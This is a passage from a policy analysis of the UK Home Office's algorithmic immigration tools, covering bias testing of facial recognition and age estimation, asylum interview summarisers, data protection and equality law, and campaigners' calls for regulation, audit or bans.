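This is much better evidence than exists for the marriage tool, but 401 people are too few to rule out a small difference. None of the 111 Black volunteers triggered a false alert, but by the usual rule of thumb the true rate could still be nearly 3%, assuming that the software searched the full set of photographs. The false alert rate is roughly proportional to the length of the watchlist, so on Holyhead's longest list, of 6,535 people, the rate for Black passengers could still be as high as one in 1,000, which is the Home Office's own limit.

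Holyhead's watchlist could also affect groups differently. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains that the makeup of a watchlist can change which groups receive false alerts. If many of the people with deportation orders come from one part of the world, passengers from there will have more lookalikes on the list, and a test with balanced photographs would not reveal the problem. The trial produced two correct alerts and no false ones, so it can't show whether some groups would receive more false alerts than others.

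The algorithm also recognises older people more reliably. At a threshold of 0.60, it found 83% of watchlisted people under 20, 89% of those aged 20 to 41, and 93% of those over 41. The Home Office treats this as a possible disadvantage for older people, since officers are more likely to stop them, but the difference affects only people who are on the watchlist.

The 2026 evaluation, the laboratory's most recent test of live facial recognition, used the same recordings to test Corsight Apollo 4, which is not the Holyhead algorithm. At a setting of 55, on a different scale from NEC's, the software found 94% of the Black men on the watchlist and 86% of the white men, a gap that could be due to chance. With the full watchlist, three volunteers set off false alerts: an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman. Three volunteers picked at random would all be non-white about one time in five, so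 this isn't proof of bias either. But at a setting of 50, the differences in false alerts were statistically significant, and the laboratory judged the system not equitable.

Both live systems therefore passed at stricter settings and failed at looser ones. An agency could lower the threshold to catch more people, and the inequality might return without any change to the software. Home Office policy commits Immigration Enforcement to monitoring differences between groups, which will matter most if it changes its threshold from 0.64.

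### Age estimates by sex and region of birth

There is more public data on age estimation, but it comes mostly from the United States. NIST compares results by sex and by six regions of birth. In 2024 it found that errors were higher for female faces and that an algorithm that performs well on some groups can perform poorly on others.

Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the gaps between groups were narrowing among the newest algorithms in May 2026. One of these, from Innovatrics, had reduced its average error for East African men and women to below 3.5 years. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that the lowest error for South Asian women was 2.5 years, compared with 2.9 for women overall from the same algorithm. So estimates are not always less accurate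 for people from ethnic minorities.

Cognitec submitted a new version to NIST on 30 April 2026, four weeks before it won the Home Office contract. Biometric Update says the new version reduced the error for East African women, but does not say by how much.

Average error is also a poor measure of unfairness, because it ignores whether the estimates are too high or too low. If the imaginary model from the earlier section on age estimation added a year and a half to its estimates for one group and subtracted a year and a half for another, its average error would be about 2.8 years for both. But with a cut-off of 21, it would class 212 of every 1,000 17-year-olds in the first group as adults, and only 40 of every 1,000 in the second.

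*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), NIST's main report on the technology, lists the size and direction of the average error for each group. The Home Office could do the same with its own test photographs. The most useful figure would be the share of 16- and 17-year-olds in each group whom the model estimates to be older than the chosen cut-off.

The American results also leave out many of the people the software would assess in Dover. The regions NIST (2026) lists include Afghanistan, Sudan and Somalia, but not Iran, Iraq, Syria or Eritrea. The better results for other groups may not apply to Eritrean boys.

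### The systems nobody has tested in public

No one has published a test of whether IPIC, ACS or Cerberus discriminates by nationality, ethnicity or sex. The argument that they do is based on how they work, or on what similar software has done.

Privacy International argues that IPIC's nationality filter may lead to direct discrimination, meaning worse treatment because of nationality. It also argues that linking people to associates with criminal justice records may disadvantage groups over-represented in police data because of past inequality. Both risks are real, but the charity inferred them from documents rather than measuring them. A manager might filter by nationality because the Home Office had arranged a removal flight to one country. To test for discrimination, an auditor would need to know how many people of each nationality met a rule's conditions, how many of them IPIC recommended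 for action, and how many of those recommendations officials later found to be mistaken.

ACS may produce worse summaries for some claimants, perhaps those who speak through an interpreter or describe events in an unfamiliar order. The 203 checks since the rollout couldn't show this reliably, even if the Home Office sorted them by language. Ten equal groups would have about 20 summaries each, so one or two extra failures could make a language look much worse. The department could learn more by changing only the claimant's name and nationality in a set of transcripts and comparing what the model leaves out.

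In a reply quoted in Bot Mutiny, the Home Office says that its asylum tools "cannot be used in isolation" and that it regularly monitors their performance. Neither point addresses whether the tools work equally well for everyone. Caseworkers can correct a bad summary if they notice it, but if bad summaries are more common for Kurdish speakers, those speakers depend more on caseworkers to catch the errors.

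In 2023, Cerberus's designers postponed bias checks, and no results have appeared since. Comparing how often the system flags each group with how often searches of that group find something would be a fairer test if the Home Office added some random checks, so that officers also searched people the system had not flagged.

In the Open Rights Group press release, Chiusi responds to the lack of evidence by saying that people should not assume AI works for migrants and should "demand evidence that it does". This is a reasonable rule for introducing new tools, since the Home Office has the data and can test its own software. But it doesn't support the stronger claim that these three systems already discriminate. The police database shows why the missing tests matter. Its algorithm was in use before officials knew how unequal its results could be.

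### Accurate software and unfair policy

If the policy itself discriminates, as critics claim, better software would not fix that. In the Windrush scandal, the Home Office wrongly treated people as illegal immigrants when they had come to Britain legally, many of them from the Caribbean decades earlier. An independent review in 2020 found "institutional ignorance and thoughtlessness towards the issue of race" in the department, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism. That finding gives critics good reason to distrust the records and habits these tools depend on, but it does not show how any of the tools behaves.

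Immigration law also treats nationalities differently on purpose. Irish citizens, unlike Afghans, can normally live in Britain without a visa, so a difference by nationality may be lawful in one case and unjustified in another. The Home Office's *Overarching Equality Impact Assessment of the Compliant Environment* assesses the equality effects of the hostile environment as a whole, under the policy's newer name. But an individual tool could add to any inequality the policy creates, so each tool needs its own assessment.

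Even if the cameras at Holyhead recognise men and women equally well, they could still lead officers to stop mostly men, because the Home Office expects most people on the watchlist to be men. Testing the cameras cannot show whether this is unfair, because that depends on how officials and courts decided whom to deport.

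## Which laws already apply to these systems?

The law requires the Home Office to consider equality before it acts, which is partly why it assesses tools such as the Holyhead cameras for discrimination. This duty alone makes it hard to accept Chiusi's description of a "regulatory vacuum". Three barristers also contradict him in the legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*. They describe "a rich tapestry of controls" on the government's use of AI, although Parliament wrote none of them specifically for AI. But these laws protect people better from some of the systems than from others, and they are hard to use for anyone who doesn't know that software played a part in their case.

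### Personal data and the immigration exemption

The UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, applies whenever the Home Office uses one of these tools to process a person's details. The department must have a lawful basis for using the data, use it fairly and openly, and keep it accurate. People have a right to know how it uses their data, to see the data and to have mistakes corrected. Asylum interviews contain many sensitive details, such as a person's health, religion or sexual orientation, which the law protects more strongly.

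Under the Data Protection Act 2018, personal data is inaccurate if it is incorrect or misleading about a fact. A summary that mentions only the first of a woman's two arrests might therefore break the law even if every sentence in it is true, though no court has ruled on a case like this.

The immigration exemption in the same Act lets the Home Office set aside most of these rights if respecting them would likely harm immigration control. ORG and the3million challenged it, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled it unlawful because it lacked necessary safeguards. Ministers rewrote it, but the High Court ruled against the new version in 2023, and the Court of Appeal agreed. Under the current version, from 2024, officials must consider each case separately and take account of the person's vulnerability.

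The exemption probably matters more for IPIC than for ACS. Officials could plausibly avoid telling Samuel that he was fourth on a list of people to consider for removal, because he might disappear if he knew. It is much harder to see how anyone could evade immigration control by learning that a computer had summarised their asylum interview. The barristers who advised Open Rights Group could not foresee how the exemption would apply to ACS.

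### Decisions that software makes alone

Data protection law has rules for decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement, if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 22 of the UK GDPR used to ban most of them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which allow more of these decisions as long as the organisation tells the person, lets them contest the decision and has someone review it on request. The limits remain tighter for decisions that use sensitive data.

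These rules probably don't cover ACS or APS, because a caseworker decides the claim. They are much more likely to cover the harm score in the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, because no official seems to exercise any judgement over the minimum tagging period it sets.

IPIC and the marriage tool are harder to classify. An official has to accept each IPIC recommendation, but accepting one hastily might not count as meaningful involvement. It isn't clear that an official reviews the marriage tool's red ratings before an investigation starts. A court would also have to consider whether an investigation that can delay a wedding by six weeks is serious enough for the rules to apply.

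Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, wants the law to be clearer on this point. It argues in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" does not amount to meaningful involvement. The Home Office has defended nearly every tool in Chiusi's report by pointing to a human in the loop.

### Equality, fairness and human rights

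The Public Sector Equality Duty, in the Equality Act 2010, requires the Home Office to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The duty governs process, so the department could comply and still use a tool that affected some groups more than others, provided it had investigated and properly considered the effect. The Act's ordinary bans on discrimination are stricter, but many of them do not apply to immigration decisions.

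In 2020, in a case brought by the civil liberties campaigner Ed Bridges, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty when it used live facial recognition. The force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court also found that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, which breached the right to private life.

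The Bridges case is the best evidence against a "regulatory vacuum", because the court reached this result without any AI statute. It also creates a problem for Cerberus, whose designers had put off checking for bias. If the Home Office still hasn't made those checks, it would struggle to show a court that it had met the equality duty.

Judges have also developed rules of fairness that bind public bodies even where no Act mentions them. An official must consider the relevant evidence, make reasonable inquiries, and avoid basing decisions on important factual mistakes. Sometimes the official must also tell the person the case against them. Courts apply these rules more strictly when more is at stake, and in asylum cases they demand "the most rigorous examination".

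The Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for the Home Office to breach the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 3 of the convention bans torture and inhuman treatment without exception, and prevents Britain from sending someone to a country where they face a real risk of either. Chiusi warns that the government wants to "modernise" the convention in ways that threaten the right to asylum, so this protection may change.

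### The AI Playbook

The Government Digital Service published the AI Playbook, a guide for civil servants, in February 2025. Its ten principles include keeping "meaningful human control at the right stage", choosing the right tool for the job, and being open with the public. Parts of it set out what departments "must" do, but it is guidance, not law. The algorithm register is also based on government policy, not an Act of Parliament.

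Courts can hold a public body to its own policy unless the body has a good reason to depart from it. The barristers think this principle is unlikely to cover the whole Playbook, but they expect judges to use the Playbook indirectly, as evidence of what a reasonable and fair department would do.

The Home Office has confirmed that it did not follow the Playbook's principles for ACS and APS, according to Open Rights Group's June briefing. It explained this by referring to the pilots, which ended in December 2024, before the Playbook existed. That is a fair excuse for the pilots, but it does not explain why the department ignored the guidance when it later rolled out both tools.

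### The legal opinion on ACS and APS

Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson signed their opinion on 22 February 2026, and ORG published it in March. They used only public information and worked for a client that campaigns against the tools, so the opinion is a well-argued case for one side. No court had ruled on either tool by early December 2026.

The barristers start from a caseworker's duty to consider everything relevant to an asylum claim, including what the claimant said and the conditions in their country. ACS and APS write new text instead of pointing to the original, so they can leave relevant facts out. The barristers see no problem if caseworkers still read all the original material, but they doubt that this happens, because the tools would then save little time. They also found no adequate safeguard to ensure it.

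The barristers are more confident about some breaches than others.

| Duty | What the barristers conclude | What the conclusion depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Telling claimants about AI and showing them the output | Failing to tell them is "likely to be unlawful" | Whether a court agrees that fairness requires it |
| Data protection | The Home Office breaks the law if summaries are inaccurate or claimants are not told or cannot correct them | Whether the immigration exemption applies |
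| Making reasonable inquiries | "Significant risk" of a breach | What testing the Home Office has done but not published |
| Considering all relevant evidence | "Significant risk" of a breach | Whether caseworkers read the full originals |
| Avoiding important factual mistakes | "Significant risk" of a breach | Whether errors in the AI text reach the decision |
| Article 3 | The process is unlikely to be rigorous enough if safeguards are missing | How good the safeguards are, including appeals |
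| Equality duty | They "cannot be satisfied" that the Home Office has complied | The unpublished equality assessment |

The barristers thought it likely that the Home Office was acting unlawfully by not informing claimants, but most of their other conclusions depend on facts they didn't have. They also wrote that using AI in asylum cases need not breach Article 3 if people review its output properly and make the final decision. Open Rights Group later went further than the barristers, writing that their opinion had found the tools "likely unlawful".

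Their argument about informing claimants is the strongest, because the Home Office doesn't dispute the facts. One precedent they cite also concerned a computer model. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that NICE, which assesses medicines for the NHS, had treated the drug company Eisai unfairly by refusing it a fully working copy of the model NICE had used to assess a drug.

The Home Office could reply that claimants already receive the transcript, and that an ACS summary is more like a caseworker's private notes, which claimants don't see either. This is a reasonable argument if caseworkers read the transcript. They have to read it to write their own notes, but with ACS they could rely on the summary instead. The legal question therefore depends partly on how caseworkers use ACS, which the Home Office has not measured.

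Some evidence since February supports the barristers' case, notably the minister's admission that claimants still aren't told and the failure rate in the Home Office's own checks. Illingworth found in October that the equality assessments were still unpublished. But the checks also show that the department is doing some of the monitoring the barristers said the law required, although they cover few summaries.

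Other evidence weakens the barristers' case. APS does give references to its sources, though they assumed that, like the pilot version of ACS, it did not. They also found no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the original material, but the minister told MPs in April that caseworkers must read all the evidence. His statement isn't an instruction to staff, but a court would want to see what staff are told before deciding that no such instruction existed.

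The barristers make a stronger case when they criticise how the tools were tested for bias. The pilot evaluation looked for differences between groups and found none, but the Home Office conceded that the numbers were "too small to fully test" for them. The barristers call it unacceptable to roll out the tools on that basis. They also argue that the department should have considered alternatives, such as software that lists the paragraphs in which a claimant mentions torture. Such an index could still miss a passage, but it would point the caseworker to the claimant's own words.

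### The complaint about IPIC

Anyone can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) to enforce data protection law, without going to court. Privacy International complained on 18 August 2025 about IPIC and the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the Home Office used the review tool for more than 1,700 tagging reviews over 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day.

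Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* lists eight kinds of alleged breach. They include giving people too little information, collecting more data than necessary, and failing to review recommendations properly. Privacy International also says the Home Office may keep some IPIC data for at least five years after deleting the rest of a person's information, and that it seems to have set no limit on how long it keeps data for the tag review tool.

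One of the more convincing allegations is that the Home Office never carried out a separate impact assessment for the tag review tool. The department relied on its assessment for IPIC because it considered the two tools' functions similar. But tracking someone's movements poses different privacy risks from ranking case files.

Privacy International's objection to the Home Office reusing data collected for other purposes is less convincing, because some of that data came from earlier immigration work and the department could argue that using it for immigration enforcement is compatible with the original purpose. The charity's claim that some decisions are wholly automated is stronger, at least for the harm score, but the claim relied on Article 22, which Parliament has since replaced.

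Privacy International asked the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data with both tools, or at least to make the tools comply with the law. Computer Weekly reports that the ICO is investigating. More than 15 months after the complaint, the ICO does not appear to have announced a result.

An earlier case suggests that the ICO can act against the Home Office, but slowly. Privacy International complained to the ICO about GPS tagging in August 2022 (*Analysis of the Disclosures following the ICO Enforcement Notice on GPS Tagging*). In July 2023, the ICO sent the Home Office a report about data protection breaches in a tagging pilot, which it has since released (ICO, 2026). The ICO issued a formal warning and an enforcement notice in March 2024, but the pilot had already ended. If the ICO took as long over IPIC, it would reach a decision in early 2027.

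The borders inspector could also look at how the tools work in practice, and the barristers urged him to examine the asylum tools. Bot Mutiny, citing WIRED, reports that his office, which is choosing its topics for next year, has asked ORG for more information. He can make recommendations to the Home Secretary but can't order the Home Office to switch anything off.

### The missing AI bill

Britain still has no general law on AI. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the idea in vaguer terms. More than two years later, no bill had appeared (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The promised law might have covered OpenAI, but it would probably have done little about IPIC, which the Home Office itself wrote.

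The Joint Committee on Human Rights has proposed a much broader law. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, concludes that many existing laws may apply to AI but that the overall picture is "patchy and confused". This is a better description than "vacuum". At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

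The committee wants a bill that bans some uses of AI and requires approval for high-risk systems before anyone deploys them. Organisations using AI that could significantly affect people would have to tell those people and explain what the AI is for. A single independent regulator would monitor harms from AI and could punish offenders. Rijo counts 20 formal recommendations.

Two of these proposals, mandatory disclosure and prior approval, would substantially affect the immigration tools. If the law required disclosure, asylum claimants would learn about ACS in time to ask for the summary, instead of having to find out from campaigners. Prior approval would require an outside body to examine a tool such as the marriage algorithm before it affected any couples. At present, the Home Office can assess its own software in private, and the courts and the ICO usually become involved only after someone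 finds out about it and complains.

The committee also objects that the law places too much responsibility on organisations that use AI and too little on the companies that build it. This matters less for the Home Office than it would for a small business. The department has its own lawyers and analysts, wrote the ACS prompt, and sets the threshold for its cameras, so it should be responsible for what the tools do. Giving OpenAI more duties would not help an asylum claimant find out what the Home Office had done with their interview.

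The government's response to the committee was due on 14 November. On 1 December ORG published an open letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, complaining that none had appeared. The ten signatories of Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) include the heads of ORG, Big Brother Watch and Public Law Project. They ask for:

- duties on everyone who develops or uses AI
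- bans on uses that are incompatible with human rights
- an independent regulator with enough power and money
- ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention, which Britain signed in 2024
- no exemptions that would weaken the protection of rights

The government appears not to have replied publicly by early December. The signatories worry that this silence reflects a wider neglect of human rights. But governments often answer committees late, so a three-week delay is weak evidence of what ministers intend.

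The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has since called for legislation too, but it focuses on the most advanced models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies gaps such as the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to stop dangerous systems. A law that filled only those gaps could leave most of the Home Office's tools unaffected.

### The European comparison

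The EU's general AI law, the AI Act of 2024, gives migrants less protection than its reputation suggests. It treats many migration tools as high-risk, including those that help officials examine asylum claims or assess the risk a traveller poses. Developers must test these systems, document them and allow for human oversight. Software that does only preparatory work can be exempt, and this might include a summary tool like ACS. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027. Statewatch's *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report* says that high-risk systems used by public authorities are exempt until at least 2031. The Act as passed in 2024 is slightly stricter, giving existing systems in the EU's large migration databases until the end of 2030 and other existing public-sector systems until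 August 2030. Statewatch also points out that police and migration authorities have exceptions to the Act's bans, including those on biometric surveillance. Authorities must register high-risk migration tools, but in a part of the EU's database that the public can't see.

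## What does the report recommend, and how have officials responded?

Chiusi wants Britain to have a robust public register of migration tools, whereas the EU keeps its register out of public view. A better register is among the easiest changes he proposes, because ministers could order it without a vote. Some others would need an Act of Parliament, and two of his five recommendations are political positions that nobody could write into law.

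### Rejecting techno-solutionism

Chiusi starts by asking the government to reject "AI techno-solutionism" and put people ahead of data about them. The Electronic Immigration Network paraphrases this as refusing to use AI as a substitute for addressing the causes of problems in immigration policy. This is a political position, but the Home Secretary could adopt a practical version by requiring officials to show, before buying a tool, what is going wrong and why AI would fix it better than alternatives such as more training or longer interviews.

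The borders inspector's work suggests this exercise would be useful. Tuckett recommended that the Home Office improve asylum casework by ending an "us and them" culture between managers and staff, treating quality as seriously as productivity, and learning from its mistakes. None of these recommendations concerned AI. In 2023 the department hurriedly recruited more than 800 caseworkers without assessing whether they had the skills the job requires. AI summaries may save these caseworkers time but won't improve their ability to weigh evidence.

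The government estimates that ACS and APS together save around an hour a case, according to Bot Mutiny, which summarises WIRED's reporting. At 17,515 cases a month, which is probably too high a number for this purpose, the time saved would equal the work of roughly 120 full-time caseworkers. Tuckett found that 882 caseworkers left the Home Office between April 2024 and May 2025, or about 120 every two months. Keeping experienced staff might speed up casework as much as the software does, and improve its quality more.

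Some of the department's problems are technical, though. Decision-making units could not use its casework system, Atlas, to find out what had happened to appeals against their decisions, so caseworkers had little chance to learn from the ones they lost. Chiusi's recommendation allows software engineers to do the work needed to fix this, since he objects to treating migration itself as a technical problem but not to every use of computers.

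The government has taken a different approach. *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes a "test-and-learn" method, in which departments pilot many uses of AI and learn quickly from real projects. In May, the Home Office minister Hanson told peers in *Radicalism* (2026), a written answer about online extremism, that the department planned to keep testing and piloting AI. This method is sensible if departments act on what they learn. But the Home Office wrote in its evaluation of ACS and APS that a full rollout would require further evaluation, and it then gave both tools to every caseworker without publishing any.

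### Bans and approval before use

Chiusi next asks the government to fill gaps in regulation, set strict rules for high-risk systems before anyone deploys them, and ban "undemocratic" uses of AI, such as watching crowds live in public places. Only Parliament could make these rules binding on future governments, although the Home Office could switch off its own cameras at any time. Chiusi thinks ministers are doing the opposite, since they have promised the world's most "unfettered" environment for AI experiments.

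Parliament could enact a ban, but it would need more precise wording, because "undemocratic" is not a legal category. Drafters would have to decide whether the Holyhead cameras count as mass surveillance of a public space. The cameras scan everyone who walks past, but only in one part of a port, and passengers are free to avoid them.

Open Rights Group's petition *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI* (2026) gives a longer list. The group wants to ban AI that allegedly predicts crime, assesses someone's risk of criminal behaviour, or uses facial recognition to capture sensitive biometric data on a mass scale. The facial recognition ban would probably apply at Holyhead, and the ban on assessing risk might cover Cerberus, which flags travellers who could be smuggling.

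Ministers could object that a ban would help people return in breach of deportation orders. The cameras correctly picked out two people on the watchlist in November 2025, but they scanned more than 10,000 faces across the three exercises. The Home Office has not published a comparison with what officers could achieve by acting on intelligence alone. Parliament has a better claim than the officials who wrote the camera policy to decide whether two alerts justify so many scans, because that is a political judgement.

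Prior approval for high-risk systems, which the Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants, is closer to something Parliament could enact. Departments tend to worry that outside approval would delay useful tools. The ACS pilot ended in October 2024 and the rollout came in April 2026, so a reviewer would have had about 18 months to examine the tool without delaying the rollout. Software changes are a harder problem, because Parliament would have to decide whether a new prompt, a different model or a lower camera threshold needed fresh approval.

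### Freedom of information and the register

The report's most specific proposals are about transparency. Chiusi wants Parliament to strengthen freedom of information law and define national security more narrowly, and he wants a robust public list of the AI tools that departments use. Parliament would have to amend the Freedom of Information Act, which doesn't define national security. Chiusi's summary doesn't specify the wording, but a definition could, for example, require officials to identify the kind of threat that disclosure would create.

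In June 2026 the ICO allowed the Home Office to withhold information that someone had requested about how it evaluated the asylum tool pilots. The ICO accepted two exemptions, one for the formulation of government policy and the other for information provided in confidence. Neither relied on national security, so a narrower definition of that term would not have helped the requester.

A more useful reform would bar departments from using the policy exemption to withhold test results once a tool is in general use. The ICO judges a refusal by the circumstances at the time of the refusal, which may have been before ACS went live. Every asylum caseworker now has the tool, so it is much harder to argue that officials need privacy to decide whether to adopt it.

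Officials might respond that they would write less candid evaluations if they expected the public to read them. This is a reasonable worry about advice to ministers, but it doesn't apply to failure rates, which aren't advice. Parliament could require departments to publish how often a tool fails while protecting their discussions of what to do about it.

The Home Office isn't the only department with AI tools missing from the register. Bot Mutiny reports that Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told WIRED her team has found 11 high-risk AI systems, including ACS and APS, that departments use but have not registered. Ministers could improve the register without waiting for Parliament by forbidding departments to use a tool until its entry is public. A legal duty would be stronger, because a court could enforce it and a later government couldn't quietly drop it.

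### Foreign suppliers and lock-in

Chiusi also wants the government to curb "outsized corporate influence" and "reclaim digital sovereignty", meaning control over the technology the state relies on. He bases this on the claim that much of the technology comes from "US, Israeli, and other foreign defence and security giants". The table lists the main suppliers known from contracts and earlier investigations.

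| System | Main known suppliers | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| ACS and APS | OpenAI (model); Microsoft (cloud service) | United States |
| IPIC | The Home Office itself | United Kingdom |
| Facial age estimation | Cognitec (software); Akhter Computers | Germany; United Kingdom |
| Phone extraction | Cellebrite, under a 2018 contract | Israel |
| Live facial recognition at Holyhead | NEC | Japan |
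| Surveillance towers | Anduril | United States |
| Drones | Tekever | Portugal |
| Cerberus | BAE Systems (development); IBM (alerts); Amazon (cloud) | United Kingdom; United States |

In six of the eight rows, a foreign company supplies the main technology, so Chiusi is right that much of it is foreign. Open Rights Group's stronger claim of "most" in its press release is also correct by this count. The table omits the marriage triage tool and the satellites because nobody has publicly identified a supplier.

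The split between British and foreign companies is more even by contract value. BAE's £38 million contract for Cerberus was worth almost exactly as much as Anduril's £21.1 million and IBM's £17 million combined. The foreign total would be higher if it included the undisclosed sums paid to Amazon, Microsoft, NEC and Tekever. The phrase "defence and security giants" fits the list less well. OpenAI sells general-purpose AI, Cognitec specialises in facial recognition, and the biggest defence company in the table is BAE, which is British.

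A department is locked in to a supplier when leaving would cost so much or take so long that it stays even on bad terms. This could happen with the towers, because the supplier would own the equipment under the terms the Home Office proposed in July 2025. A department that wanted to change supplier would have no towers to hand over, so a rival would have to find sites and build its own, whereas Anduril's were already standing.

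Cerberus shows that the Home Office can still depend on Amazon when it hires a British developer. Owning the intellectual property in BAE's work should make it easier for the Home Office to hire another developer, but moving the software off Amazon's cloud could mean rewriting any parts that rely on Amazon's own services.

ACS should be easier to move to another company's model, because its prompt is a set of written instructions that officials could reuse. The main task would be testing the tool again. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI told WIRED it will retire GPT-4 in January. ORG identifies the model behind the asylum tools as GPT-4o, so the January date may not apply to them. Whenever the Home Office has to change models, the 22% failure rate will be for a version that caseworkers no longer use. A newer model would probably write better summaries, but the department would need to check.

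The Home Office has changed suppliers before, buying an Idemia algorithm for the police database after tests exposed the racial gap in Cognitec's false matches. Those tests gave it a reason to switch and a way to compare the new algorithm with the old one. Departments could protect themselves from lock-in by keeping their own test data, holding open competitions, and making sure every contract gives them the right to take their data elsewhere.

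In June 2026, Open Rights Group (ORG) asked MPs to support an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would require ministers to draw up a strategy for digital sovereignty. A strategy wouldn't change any contract by itself. In *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*, the group also warns that departments risk being tied to "mostly large US technology companies" at a time of economic coercion between countries.

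Preferring domestic suppliers could backfire if their products were worse. A woman whose summary omits her second arrest is no better off if a British company wrote the software. The government can regain some control without a British version of every product, but it needs to be able to leave a supplier. That depends more on the contract than on the company's nationality.

### Politics beyond AI

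The last recommendation is to avoid "reverse solutionism", the mistaken belief that fixing or banning AI would fix immigration policy. Chiusi wants critics to make their objections to AI part of a wider challenge to "prejudicial, ideologically driven anti-immigration politics". This is advice to campaigners rather than a policy proposal, since no government is likely to describe its own politics that way. At Holyhead, for example, a camera that never made a mistake would still find people for deportation, so improving its accuracy would do little to satisfy someone who thinks the deportations are wrong.

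ORG already campaigns along these lines. Its page *Migrant Digital Justice* describes a joint challenge to right-to-work checks with two migrants' organisations. The group also calls for "Digital Sanctuary", the idea that refugees need protection for their identity and data as well as their physical safety.

This approach could lose ORG allies. Someone who wants much lower immigration may still want accurate asylum summaries, because a wrong refusal can lead to an expensive appeal and a wrong grant lets someone stay who doesn't qualify. They might support an audit or a public register, but not a campaign against anti-immigration politics. Chiusi could reply that technical improvements alone make a harsh policy look respectable. He may be right, but ORG would probably get its audit sooner if it argued for the audit separately from its case against anti-immigration politics.

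Chiusi writes that with a wider challenge of this kind, AI could become "a tool of humanitarian assistance", though his summary gives no examples. These might include software that translates advice for people at a reception centre, or a system that alerts lifeboats to a sinking dinghy. The Channel towers may be able to alert lifeboats, so his objection to them seems to be mainly about who controls the technology and for what purpose.

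### Suspension, audit or ban

The ChatGPT briefing makes narrower demands. In it, Open Rights Group asks the Home Office to:

- suspend ACS and APS, and take steps to help the asylum applicants they have already affected
- commission an independent evaluation and audit of both tools in live use, and publish the results
- ask the borders inspector to investigate the tools
- keep AI out of asylum decisions unless it has consulted properly and complies with the law and human rights principles

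The Home Secretary could do all of this without new legislation. The law lets her ask the inspector to report on a particular matter, as Tuckett explains in an annex to his report. The hardest part would be helping people the tools have already affected. Officials would need to identify which claims involved an AI summary and compare each summary with the transcript. They could start with refusals under appeal, where a correction would do the most immediate good.

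Suspending the tools might encourage some caseworkers to use unofficial ones. Inspectors had already found evidence of staff using ChatGPT and Copilot in decision letters. In July 2026 a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of WIRED's report. It is not publicly known whether ACS or APS was involved. If an official had used a public chatbot, suspending the approved tools wouldn't have prevented the mistake. But the department has to enforce its chatbot rules anyway, and the risk that staff will break them is a poor reason to keep a faulty tool.

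ORG's campaign material goes further than the briefing. *Ban AI tools in asylum decision making* argues that AI should not change the information behind an asylum decision. ORG's petition to the prime minister asks for a ban on AI that would "make decisions about people" in asylum and immigration cases. Read literally, the petition wouldn't cover ACS, because a caseworker makes the decision. A ban on AI that changes the information would cover ACS, but might also rule out machine translation of a claimant's documents.

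An audit could also weaken the case for a permanent ban. If an auditor found that ACS left important facts out of 10% of its summaries, while caseworkers working alone missed such facts in 20% of interviews, the Home Office might be able to bring ACS back under the briefing's conditions. Supporters of a ban would then have to argue that software shouldn't summarise interviews even if it misses fewer important facts than caseworkers do.

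That view is defensible, because a person describing torture may be owed another person's full attention. Ribeiro-Addy seems to hold it, since she told WIRED, "I just don't think it's appropriate that machines are doing that." ORG's call for an audit would be stronger if ORG explained whether any result could change its mind.

### The Home Office and MPs

By early December 2026, no minister appeared to have replied publicly to the five recommendations. Bot Mutiny reports that a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that caseworkers use AI "only to assist in navigating interview records and policy information". "Navigating" fairly describes what APS does, but it fits ACS poorly because ACS writes a new account of the interview.

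The department told the Guardian that AI "does not replace or automate the role of human decision-makers". The statement may be true of asylum claims, but it is less reassuring about the marriage triage tool, which may in effect determine whom officials investigate. It also doesn't address Chiusi's complaints about secrecy or dependence on suppliers.

The number of people waiting for an initial asylum decision halved in the year to June 2026, but ACS can't have contributed much because it went live only about two months before that period ended. WIRED also reported a sharp rise in appeals. The Home Office has promised updated evaluations, which would be a better answer to its critics than the fall in the backlog, but it does not appear to have published them yet.

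The Home Office still plans to use AI to estimate asylum seekers' ages. Government Technology's *Human rights groups urge Home Office to abandon asylum seeker AI age checks* reports that campaigners addressed their June letter to Norris, then the minister. The signatories asked for a response by 9 July, according to the text of the letter in Human Rights Watch's *UK Home Office should halt AI experiment on children seeking asylum* (2026), but Foxglove was still asking for the impact assessments in late October.

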